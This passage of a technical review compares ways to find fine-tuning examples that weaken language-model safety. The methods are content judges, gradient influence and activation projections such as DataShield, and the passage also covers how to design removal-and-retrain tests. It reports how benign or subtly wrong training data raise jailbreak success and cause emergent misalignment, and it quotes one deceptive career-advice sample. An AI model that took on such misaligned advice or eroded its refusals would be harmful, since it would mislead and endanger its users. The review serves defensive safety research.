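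Content ratings can work very well when the harmful data look harmful. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. They then tested several filtering methods, using each to remove 6,000 examples before retraining.

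| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all the risky advice and eliminated the misalignment. Its prompt covered more than toxicity, including patterns that might indirectly encourage the behaviour, such as deference to the user. EK-FAC removed more risky examples than the activation score did, but left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a filter catches may therefore be a poor guide to how much it reduces misalignment, though chance differences between training runs could also have contributed to this result.

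A classifier can also recognise harmful text almost perfectly and still be worse than EK-FAC at choosing which examples to remove, as Paulo and colleagues found on a mixture of good and bad advice.

Benign data are harder still, because there is little harmful content to detect. Reddy and colleagues had a language model rate every example in Tulu 3 from 0 to 5 for safety, with instructions strict enough to penalise financial advice without a disclaimer. Averaged over three seeds, a small Qwen model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% after training without the worst-rated fifth. Removing the fifth with the highest gradient scores instead lowered the ASR to 37%.

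The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. A mathematics problem contains little for a safety rating to measure, and a scale from 0 to 5 cannot finely rank almost a million examples. Many of the problems probably had tied scores, in which case the judge's removals from these collections may have been close to random.

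### The compliance direction

Activation scores use the model the developer plans to fine-tune, so the same text can score differently on different models. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its score on the idea that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant but no less able to recognise harmful requests.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B. Benign fine-tuning moved the model's activations for harmful requests noticeably towards compliance but only slightly towards those for harmless requests. Harmful and harmless requests also remained easy to separate by their activations. These results fit the explanation, although information that a researcher can find in the activations may no longer influence the model's answers.

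To calculate the compliance direction, Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. For each layer *l*, they computed

$$v_l = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big[h_l(u_i) - h_l(r_i)\big]$$

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the harmful answer to request *i*, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the refusal, and *h*<sub>l</sub> is the average activation over the tokens of an answer. Both answers follow the same request, so much of what comes from the request cancels out. The direction still contains everything else that differs between the two kinds of answer, which may include their format and tone as well as compliance. It isn't only a measure of harmful content, however. Helpful answers to harmless requests also fall on the compliant side, and refusals of harmless requests fall on the other.

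### Choosing a layer

The next step is to find the layer where the direction best separates compliance from refusal. Zhang and colleagues give each layer a score:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^{\top} S_l^{\text{inter}}\, v_l}{v_l^{\top}\,(S_l^{\text{inter}} + S_l^{\text{intra}})\, v_l}$$

The two matrices measure variation between the groups and within them, so the score is the share of the variance along the direction that lies between compliant answers and refusals, just as η² was the share between datasets. If the group means are 3 and −3 and each group has a variance of 1, the between-group variance is 9 and the score is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. For this step, the researchers used the activation at the last token of each answer and standardised the activations to compare layers.

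DataShield chose layer 14 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 for Qwen2.5. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, which introduced an earlier activation method called LARF, chose nearly the same layers using a different test. It strengthened and weakened each layer by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Layers 13, 13 and 18, respectively, had the largest effect. This agreement is reassuring because DataShield's test shows only where compliance is visible in the activations, while LARF's shows where changing the model alters its refusals.

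### The shift score

A training answer can be compliant without teaching the model anything new. DataShield therefore compares it with the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{CSS}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot \hat v$$

Here *y*′ is the training answer, *y* is the model's own answer, and *v̂* is the compliance direction scaled to length one. If the training answer and the model's own answer both have a projection of 5 on this direction, the shift is 0. If in another example the training answer has a projection of 4 and the model's own answer has a projection of 1, the shift is 3. The second example ranks higher even though its training answer is less compliant.

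Generating an answer to every request takes time, so in practice Zhang and colleagues replace *h*(*y*) with the activation at the last token of the request. This weakens the comparison, because if that activation poorly predicts the model's own answer, an example can score highly for being compliant even when the model would have answered the same way.

### Training on the highest and lowest scores

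Zhang and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune models on the 1,000 highest-scored examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scored. One of their three safety tests was DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Llama 3 answered 12.75% of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning. Bi-Anchoring in the table is Zhang and colleagues' implementation of He and colleagues' gradient method.

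| Score | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 63.75% | 1.50% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| LARF | 50.50% | 1.25% | 81.50% | 9.50% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 51.25% | 30.00% | 79.25% | 55.50% |
| Llama Guard | 43.75% | 18.75% | 82.50% | 66.75% |

Random sets of 1,000 examples gave an ASR of 36.75% for Alpaca and 37.00% for Dolly. DataShield's highest-scored examples gave a much higher ASR, and its lowest-scored examples brought the ASR below the model's original level. The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 on both datasets and for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca. For Qwen2.5 on Dolly, the highest-scored examples also gave a far higher ASR than random ones, but the lowest-scored examples left it at 10.20%, slightly above the original 9.50%. ASR doesn't measure whether these models also refused more harmless requests.

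Llama Guard had some success on Alpaca, but on Dolly, training on the thousand examples it rated safest still damaged safety more than training on random sets. If the ratings reflected the examples' effects, those thousand should have done less damage. With Llama 3.1, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher after training on the Dolly examples rated safest (55.25%) than after training on those rated most dangerous (40.75%). The researchers also used Llama Guard to judge the fine-tuned models' replies, yet it could not reliably identify the training data that led to harmful ones.

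However, the random baseline for Dolly is uncertain. For models trained on random sets of a thousand Dolly examples, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports 55.25% for Llama 3 and 54.00% for Llama 3.1 on the same test, while DataShield reports 37.00% and 21.50%. On HEx-PHI, another safety test, DataShield's random results for Alpaca and Dolly are identical on all three models, which suggests a copying error. Against the higher baseline, Llama Guard's safest Dolly examples still do more damage than random ones on Llama 3, but about the same on Llama 3.1. DataShield's ranking remains very strong when its thousand highest-scoring examples are compared with its thousand lowest, which avoids the uncertain baseline.

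Zhang and colleagues also took 10,000 random examples from each dataset and removed the highest-scoring 20%. For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, this lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 32.50%, compared with 52.00% for Bi-Anchoring. For Llama 3 on Dolly, the ASR fell only from 79.00% to 60.00%, so the remaining examples could still cause most of the loss of safety.

The comparison has no baseline that removes examples at random, so it doesn't show how much of each drop came from training on less data. Some of the table is also unreliable. On all three safety tests, Bi-Anchoring's results for Llama 3 on Dolly are identical to those for Qwen2.5 without filtering.

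### What seven datasets add

DataShield also supports its score for single examples with a correlation between dataset averages. It uses seven datasets of harmful, harmless or borderline requests, each with both accepting and refusing answers. It compares the mean shift score with GPT-4's mean rating, from 0 to 100, of how fully the answers complied. It reports a correlation above 0.9 (p < 0.001) for all three models.

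If each dataset contributed one point, a p-value below 0.001 would require a correlation of at least 0.951. If each dataset's accepting and refusing answers were separate points, there would be 14 points, and a correlation of 0.9 would be enough. But the correlation could then come almost entirely from the gap between acceptance and refusal, which the researchers used to construct the direction. For Alpaca and Dolly, they made the two groups from stock phrases, such as "I cannot comply with that" for refusals.

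The correlation suggests that the score measures compliance across varied requests. It can't show that the score ranks ordinary Alpaca answers correctly, since nearly all of those comply and the relevant differences are much smaller. It also isn't direct evidence about safety after training, because GPT-4 rated the answers in the datasets and no model was fine-tuned for this test.

Zhang and colleagues use the result to justify replacing the model's own answer with the last token of the request. They could test this replacement more directly by generating the model's answers for a few hundred Alpaca examples, calculating both versions of the score and comparing the rankings. The evidence that the score can identify damaging examples within a dataset comes from their retraining experiments, which test groups of a thousand or more examples.

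### Projections as simplified influence functions

Before DataShield, *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) compared training answers with the model's own answers, using a direction that represents a character trait such as sycophancy. It tested the resulting score on whole datasets and on single samples, but only the single-sample tests are relevant to choosing which examples to remove.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this kind of score relates to an influence function. Their target behaviour is the size of the model's activation along a chosen direction **v**, such as one for an "evil" character. If *a* is the activation at one layer, a small training step on example *z* changes the target in proportion to

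$$-\,\mathbf v^{\top} M\,\nabla_a \ell(z), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$$

Each matrix *J* describes how the activations for one text respond to changes in the weights. Their product, *M*, therefore describes how a change learned from the training text carries over to the test text. This expression already leaves out the curvature. Replacing *M* with the identity matrix gives

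$$-\,\mathbf v^{\top}\nabla_a \ell(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues then assume that training moves the activations from those of the model's own answer *y* towards those of the training answer *y*′. This gives the projection difference, the score in *Persona Vectors*:

$$\mathbf v^{\top}\big[a(x,y') - a(x,y)\big]$$

DataShield's shift score has the same form. An even simpler version, the vector filter, drops the model's own answer and uses only the projection of the training answer.

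The derivation suggests that these scores should fail when the training text and the test question are unlike. Setting *M* to the identity assumes that whatever the model learns from the text carries over unchanged to the question, which is less plausible when one is a mathematics problem and the other asks for advice about revenge.

The experiments by Kowal and colleagues fit this expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half the examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They then removed high-scoring or low-scoring examples, retrained the models and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic they were. For the evil trait in Qwen, the projections did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely,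 and the projection difference was less reliable than the influence-based scores.

The version with gradients and a concept direction did best in those tests. But in the sycophancy tests on Qwen, the projection difference, which takes less compute, did best on opinions and medical advice. Scores that used the same direction, with or without gradients, tended to agree with each other more than the projections agreed with ordinary influence functions. So a ranking can depend on the choice of target behaviour as well as on the choice between gradients and activations.

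Projections are much faster than influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse curvature.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English data raised Qwen2-7B's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of the benefit may have come from using less data, since the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training.

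### A probe for one behaviour

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) starts from a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Its developers trained it by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. After DPO, the model often complied with harmful requests that also contained a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words".

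The researchers found 150 requests on which DPO had produced this change. For each one, they subtracted the activations for the pre-DPO model's refusal from those for the post-DPO model's compliance, then averaged the differences to get a direction. They computed all activations with the pre-DPO model. Adding the direction to that model's activations made it comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but had little effect on the same requests without one. The direction therefore influenced this specific behaviour rather than making the model more compliant in general.

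Each training pair's score was the cosine similarity between the direction and the difference in activations, accepted answer minus rejected answer. Many of the highest-scoring pairs contained crude or sexual requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Repeating DPO without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

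At this size, the activation score did better than both a toxicity judge and an adaptation of the gradient method LESS. When the researchers removed the fewest pairs, the judge and the gradient method did better. A developer who can remove only a few examples might therefore choose a different method from one who can remove 8% of the data.

The activation score cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the direction, for which Goodfire generated 8,000 candidate requests and sampled hundreds of answers to each.

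### Activations against gradients

These results mostly favour activations, but He and colleagues had earlier found gradients more consistent. Their activation method compared each example's last-token activations with those of harmful examples. On GSM8K, it ranked the problems in the wrong order, with the 100 highest-scored leading to an ASR of 18.3% and the 100 lowest-scored to 47.3%. With gradients, the ASR was 53.4% for the highest-scored and 19.4% for the lowest-scored. They argued that activations are a noisier guide because they don't describe how training changes the model.

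However, their activation method used only unsafe references, while their main gradient method used both safe and unsafe ones. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on the 100 highest-scored examples show how much this matters:

| Method | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, unsafe references only | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Gradients, unsafe references only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Gradients, both references | 66.5% | 53.3% |

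With only unsafe references, activations did better than gradients on both datasets. With safe references added, gradients did better on Dolly, but that advantage depended on the model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same Dolly examples gave an ASR of 63.1% for the activation selection and 64.3% for the gradient selection.

Activation scores benefit from safe references too. On Llama 3 with Alpaca, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* found that using only unsafe references made the thousand top-ranked examples less damaging and the thousand bottom-ranked examples more damaging. DataShield uses both safe and unsafe answers in its compliance direction, so part of its improvement over He and colleagues' activation method may come from its choice of references.

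The training also differed. He and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 examples, while Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune newer models on 1,000. Even the same method can give quite different results in different studies. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Bi-Anchoring ranked highest led to an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 11.00% in the LARF study and 28.50% in the DataShield study. He and colleagues also concluded that activations can fail on mathematics data, and the GSM8K results in *Concept Influence* provide some independent support for this.

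DataShield did better than Bi-Anchoring, which considers only the first ten tokens of each answer. The comparison may also change with SimpleLoRIF, the most recent gradient method, which uses the whole text. Reddy and colleagues found that SimpleLoRIF filtered Tulu 3 better than their own implementation of He and colleagues' method, but they did not test it against DataShield.

Scoring examples with gradients no longer has to be slow. Zhang and colleagues took half an hour to score 10,000 Alpaca examples on one graphics processor with DataShield, and three and a half hours with Bi-Anchoring. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, SimpleLoRIF would score 10,000 Tulu 3 examples in about five minutes, though on a faster processor and with a much smaller model.

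## Removing examples and retraining

Scores from gradients, activations or content predict how a model would have behaved without certain examples. A removal test checks such a prediction by retraining the model without them. This closely matches the definition of an example's effect, and it needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss or the meaning of a direction in the activations. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) call retraining without an example the "conceptual gold standard" that influence functions approximate.

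Retraining with fresh seeds still differs from the counterfactual because it estimates only how a new model would behave on average without the data. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes this from how one particular model would have turned out. The average is enough for a developer choosing data for the next training run, but it helps less with explaining why an existing model gave a certain answer, because part of that answer may come from the seed.

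### Why researchers remove groups

The effect of removing one example is usually smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers without one image at a time and tested whether the change in loss on a test image was distinguishable from the noise. With 500 training photographs, the average p-value was 0.69 when each run had a new random start, and 0.49 when every run began from the same weights and only the order of the data varied. With 150 handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025, respectively.

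Fine-tuning resembles the case with fixed starting weights, because every run begins from the same chat model. But fine-tuning datasets are usually much larger than 500 examples, so each example tends to have a smaller effect.

A short calculation shows how much grouping helps. Call each version of the dataset, together with its training runs, an arm. With *k* runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error of a difference is again σ√(2/*k*). For a true effect of size *d* to be twice its standard error, each arm needs

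$$k = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. Suppose σ is 5 points, and removing 1,000 examples lowers ASR by 5 points. Eight runs per arm are enough. If each of the 1,000 examples contributed equally, the effect of one would be 0.005 points, and detecting it would take eight million runs per arm.

### Designing the test

The researcher should choose the ranking before retraining begins. Someone who tries ten scoring methods and reports the one that worked best will tend to pick one with lucky seeds. With three runs per arm and a σ of 5 points, the best of ten useless rankings would appear to lower ASR by more than 4 points on average.

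The next step is to retrain the model on three reduced datasets: one without the highest-scoring examples, one without the same number of lowest-scoring examples, and one without the same number of random examples. The random removal shows the effect of having less data. If the scores are informative, removing the lowest-scoring examples should make the model less safe than removing random ones, because high-scoring examples then make up a larger part of the data. If removing examples from either end makes the model safer, the score may be picking out unusual examples at both ends instead of harmful ones at the top.

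Removing a fifth of the data also removes a fifth of the weight updates, unless the researcher changes the number of passes. Since ASR can rise and fall during training, a model might look safer just because its run was shorter. Repeating some of the remaining examples keeps the number of updates equal, but the model then sees each remaining example 1.25 times on average. Both choices change more than which examples are removed, so it is best to try both. Paulo and colleagues did so in their study of bad advice and found almost no difference.

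Each arm then needs several runs. With σ at 5 points, a 5-point difference between two arms gives the following results:

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 points | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.0 points | 2.4 |

Two equally safe datasets would appear to differ by 5 points or more about one time in five with three runs per arm, and about one time in seventy with twelve. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs for each filtered dataset, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. With eight runs per arm, a true 5-point effect equals two standard errors. A test with that threshold would still miss the effect about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. About 16 runs per arm would be enough to detect the effect four times out of five.

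Using the same seed for a run with the examples and a run without them can reduce the noise, because some of the random variation may cancel when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, three pairs estimate the difference as precisely as six unpaired runs with the examples and six without. The benefit may be small in practice, because removing examples also changes which of the remaining ones appear together in a batch.

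Finally, the test requests should differ from those used to produce the ranking. A ranking based on unsafe answers to fifty requests may identify the examples that affect those answers but miss examples that affect answers to other requests. The researcher should also check whether the result depends on when the model is measured. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in small language models, compared removing influential sentences with removing an equally large random group. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more in all 75 comparisons, both at each model's best checkpoint and after 40 passes through the data.

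Noise also makes scoring methods look worse than they are. To grade a method, researchers often retrain on many random subsets of the data and correlate its predictions with the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the expected size of the distortion:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

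Here *R* is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a method with a true correlation of 0.8 would score about 0.38 with one run per subset and 0.62 with five. For two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so the same method would score at least 0.68 with one run. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, which leaves more runs for additional subsets.

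### The SafeTulu experiment

To test removal, Reddy and colleagues made SafeTulu by removing the fifth of Tulu 3's examples (about 188,000) that SimpleLoRIF scored highest. They trained three small models (Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Olmo 2 1B) and one larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with three seeds per arm.

The main test used the GCG attack on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. These requests were separate from the unsafe responses used to produce the ranking. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR).

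| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Language model judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for every model. Comparing it with random removal shows how much of the drop came from choosing examples by their gradients. For Qwen, SafeTulu lowered ASR by 10.7 points from the full dataset while random removal raised it by 4.3, so the choice of examples made a difference of 15 points. For Llama 8B, random removal lowered ASR by 2 points, so the choice of examples accounts for 2.7 points of SafeTulu's 4.7-point drop.

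With three runs per arm, a difference must be at least about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Based on the published figures, the gap between SafeTulu and random removal is 5.8 standard errors for Qwen and about 14 for Llama 1B, but only 2.6 for Olmo and 2.9 for Llama 8B. The evidence is strong for the first two models and borderline for the other two, although the direction is the same in all four. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the paper lists only one seed for shuffling the data. If all three runs used that seed, their spread doesn't include variation from the order of the examples.

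The paper also lists a single number of training steps, 2,297, so the models probably received equal numbers of updates. No model was trained without the lowest-scoring examples, a test that would have shown whether the ranking also works for the examples ranked safest.

SafeTulu's advantage was smaller under ActorBreaker, an attack that begins with innocent questions and approaches the harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu again gave the lowest ASR for all four models, between 2.7 and 6 points below random removal, but no gap exceeded 2.3 standard errors. The improvements don't seem to come from the models refusing more requests in general. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the SafeTulu models' refusal rates were within four points of those of models trained on the full dataset. Scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge also changed little in most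 cases.

### Was the judge a fair comparison?

The language model judge appears to have done no better than random removal for Llama 1B and Olmo, but the size of the filter put the judge at a disadvantage. Reddy and colleagues broke ties in the judge's ratings at random, and its filter removed almost equal shares of the three mathematics subsets. It also removed almost equal shares, 15.5% to 15.7%, of four other subsets covering code, science, tables and synthetic tasks.

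Rates this uniform suggest that nearly all the examples in those seven subsets had the same rating and that the filter removed about 15.5% of them at random. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 had a worse rating, and nearly three quarters of the judge's removals were random. The arm would then be mostly a second random arm, and we could learn little from its results about ratings of harmful content.

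Reddy and colleagues also varied the share they removed, using Llama 1B:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the difference between the two filters is smaller than its standard error. The gradient score has a clear advantage at 20%, where the judge had probably run out of examples it could tell apart. These results give a developer who plans to remove only 5% of the data little reason to prefer the gradient score.

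The gradient filter's benefit had disappeared when it removed 40% of the data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the larger filters began to remove examples that support safety. Training on a smaller and less varied dataset could also explain the loss, and removing a random 40% for comparison would help to separate the two explanations. The 20% share gave the best result of the four for Llama 1B, so that model's result may be slightly overstated if they chose the share after seeing all four results.

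### What a successful removal leaves open

ASR can fall after removal even if some of the removed examples did no harm. The SafeTulu filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two subsets that deal with harmful requests. One removed example printed in the paper is a short refusal of an illegal request, which one would expect to make a model safer. The score was based only on comparisons with unsafe responses, and a refusal can share a topic with those. Keeping such refusals might make the filtered dataset safer still.

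The result also doesn't show which property of the removed examples caused the damage. In NuminaMath, one of the mathematics subsets, the filter was 1.71 times as likely to remove a solution containing a Python error message as an average example. The average removal rate there was 7.9%, so the filter still kept about 86% of the solutions with error messages. Reddy and colleagues describe such patterns as "suggestive rather than established".

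In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi et al. (2026) also found that the choice of which examples to remove matters. They filtered out the training examples closest to features inside the model that they associate with toxic content. This reduced emergent misalignment by 34.5%, far more than random removal did and more than filtering with a language model judge.

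### Redundant and complementary examples

A removal test can also miss examples that matter. Suppose A and B are two groups of examples in a larger dataset. The table gives invented ASRs for models trained on the rest of the dataset with neither group, one group, or both added.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant groups | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Complementary groups | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

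If groups A and B are redundant, removing either one from the full dataset changes nothing, because the other is enough to cause the damage, but removing both lowers ASR by 40 points. If the groups are complementary, removing either one lowers ASR by 40 points, and so does removing both. Adding the separate effects gives 0 points in the redundant case and 80 in the complementary case, although the joint effect is 40 in both.

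To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs all four versions of the dataset and can calculate the interaction:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{both}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{A} - \mathrm{ASR}_{B} + \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction is −40 for the redundant groups, +40 for the complementary ones and 0 when the effects add up. It combines the noise of four arms, so its standard error is 2σ/√*k* with *k* runs per arm. If σ is 5 points, each arm needs 16 runs for an interaction of 5 points to equal two standard errors, twice as many as for a simple difference of that size.

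Real datasets contain a lot of redundancy. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about particular facts in language models' training data. Removal generally made the models less likely to learn a fact, but did not always prevent it. Similarly, if ASR stays high after a developer removes the suspected examples, those examples may still be harmful, because similar ones may remain in the data.

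Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show how identical examples hide each other. They studied logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. If the influence function assigns an effect *I* to one example, the effect of removing *m* copies of it is approximately

$$\frac{m\,I}{1-mh}$$

where *h* is the share of the loss's curvature in the relevant direction that comes from one copy. Suppose *h* is 0.09. Removing one copy has an effect of about 1.1*I*. Removing ten copies has an effect of 100*I*, although the influence scores add up to only 10*I*. While some copies remain, they hold the model in place. Once all ten are gone, little is left in the data to do so.

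Koh and colleagues then compared influence estimates with actual retraining for 1,700 groups in each of five datasets. The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and most consisted of similar examples, which should have made the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers could not fully explain why the ranking was so accurate, and constructed artificial data on which it failed.

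They also tested groups that already existed in the data. The most prolific contributor to a collection of sentence pairs had written 35,000 examples, and retraining without those examples made the model worse, as the influence estimate had predicted. But across contributors, the number of examples did not indicate how much influence they had. A developer whose data come from several suppliers could run the same kind of test by removing one supplier's data at a time.

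### Scores that allow for overlap

Summed scores are especially problematic when used to select examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which ranks examples by their individual influence and selects the highest-ranked ones. It identifies the assumption that these effects add up as a significant concern. For example, two near-duplicates can both rank highly even when the second adds almost nothing to the first.

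Heo and colleagues add a term for overlap. Let *u*<sub>i</sub> be the change in the weights that the influence function associates with example *i*, and *u*<sub>S</sub> the sum of these changes over a group *S*. If *f* is the target behaviour and *N* the number of training examples, the estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

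where *H*<sub>f</sub> is the curvature of *f*. The first part is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second contains a term for every pair of examples, which is large when both would move the weights in similar directions. For ten identical examples, the first part is ten times as large as for one, and the second is a hundred times as large.

Suppose *f* is the loss on an unsafe answer, so a higher value means a safer model. Removing examples that encourage the answer raises *f*, and if *f* curves upwards, the overlap term raises it further. The effect of removing the group is then larger than the sum of the individual scores, which agrees with Koh and colleagues' results. In tests on six small models, including the overlap term improved the correlation between predictions and actual retraining results by up to 0.67.

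The overlap mattered in a language model too. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions and tested it on seven tasks. The average score was 57.3 when they selected examples by summed influence, 63.0 when they selected at random, and 66.9 when they corrected for overlap. On school mathematics problems, the model answered 19.4% correctly after selection by summed influence and 46.8% after random selection. These tasks test ability, but a ranking by similarity to unsafe answers could be just as repetitive. If one kind of harmful example filled the top of the list, removing those examples would leave other harmful kinds in the dataset.

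### Keeping a subset is a different experiment

Many studies test a ranking by training only on the highest-scoring examples, as He and colleagues did with 100 examples from Alpaca. This tests whether those examples are enough to weaken safety, while removing them from the full dataset tests whether the damage depends on them. In the invented table, when the groups are redundant, adding group A alone raises ASR to 50%, but removing A from the full dataset has no effect. When the groups are complementary, adding A alone has no effect, but removing it prevents all the damage.

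Training on a small part of a dataset can give a very different impression of the data than removing part of it. In Paulo and colleagues' study, training on 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, but removing the most influential 20% lowered misalignment by only about 5 points. A developer who saw only the first result might expect that removing a small share of the examples would solve the problem, but the remaining 80% was more than enough to misalign the model.

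### Effects that depend on the rest of training

The result of a removal test also depends on what else the model has learned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language so that they could control both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned each model to misbehave on one task in one subject area and measured how far the misbehaviour spread to other areas.

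Changing the share of one type of pretraining example from 32.5% to 100% raised the rate of misalignment in other areas from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task. The rate stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task. All the models had the same kind of misaligned fine-tuning, so removing it would have appeared about twice as beneficial in one model as in another. Askin and colleagues varied whole collections of data, so their experiment shows interactions between stages of training, not between pairs of single examples.

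In one of their experiments with ordinary language models, a model wrote its own answers to harmless questions, and a misaligned teacher model guided its training by assigning a probability to each token. In one version, a judge removed the misaligned answers, 15% to 20% of the data, before they could affect the weights. After three passes, the model was still as misaligned as it had been without the filter, because the teacher's probabilities for the remaining answers were enough to pass on the misalignment.

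## Length, loss, harmfulness and influence compared on the same data

Removal tests can also compare rival explanations. A researcher can rank one set of examples by several properties, use each ranking to remove the same number of examples, and retrain. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI did this with response length, training loss, a harmfulness rating, gradient similarity and EK-FAC. All five rankings cover the same examples, whereas the studies discussed so far mostly differ in their data, models and safety tests.

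### Five rankings of the same advice

The data come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not.

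Paulo and colleagues used the datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. In one example, a user wants to explain a three-year career break, and the answer recommends pretending to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. They set aside 100 examples from each dataset and used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, for one pass over the other 5,900.

They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each. Some were about the model's views, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and others asked for help, such as with a pan of burning oil. A second language model acted as judge and rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned. These ratings measure emergent misalignment rather than attack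 success rate (ASR), so the results may not hold for fine-tuning that makes models refuse less often.

The researchers rated harmfulness with WildGuard, a content classifier. Because it labelled every example of bad advice unsafe, they ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label.

### Removing a fifth of the career advice

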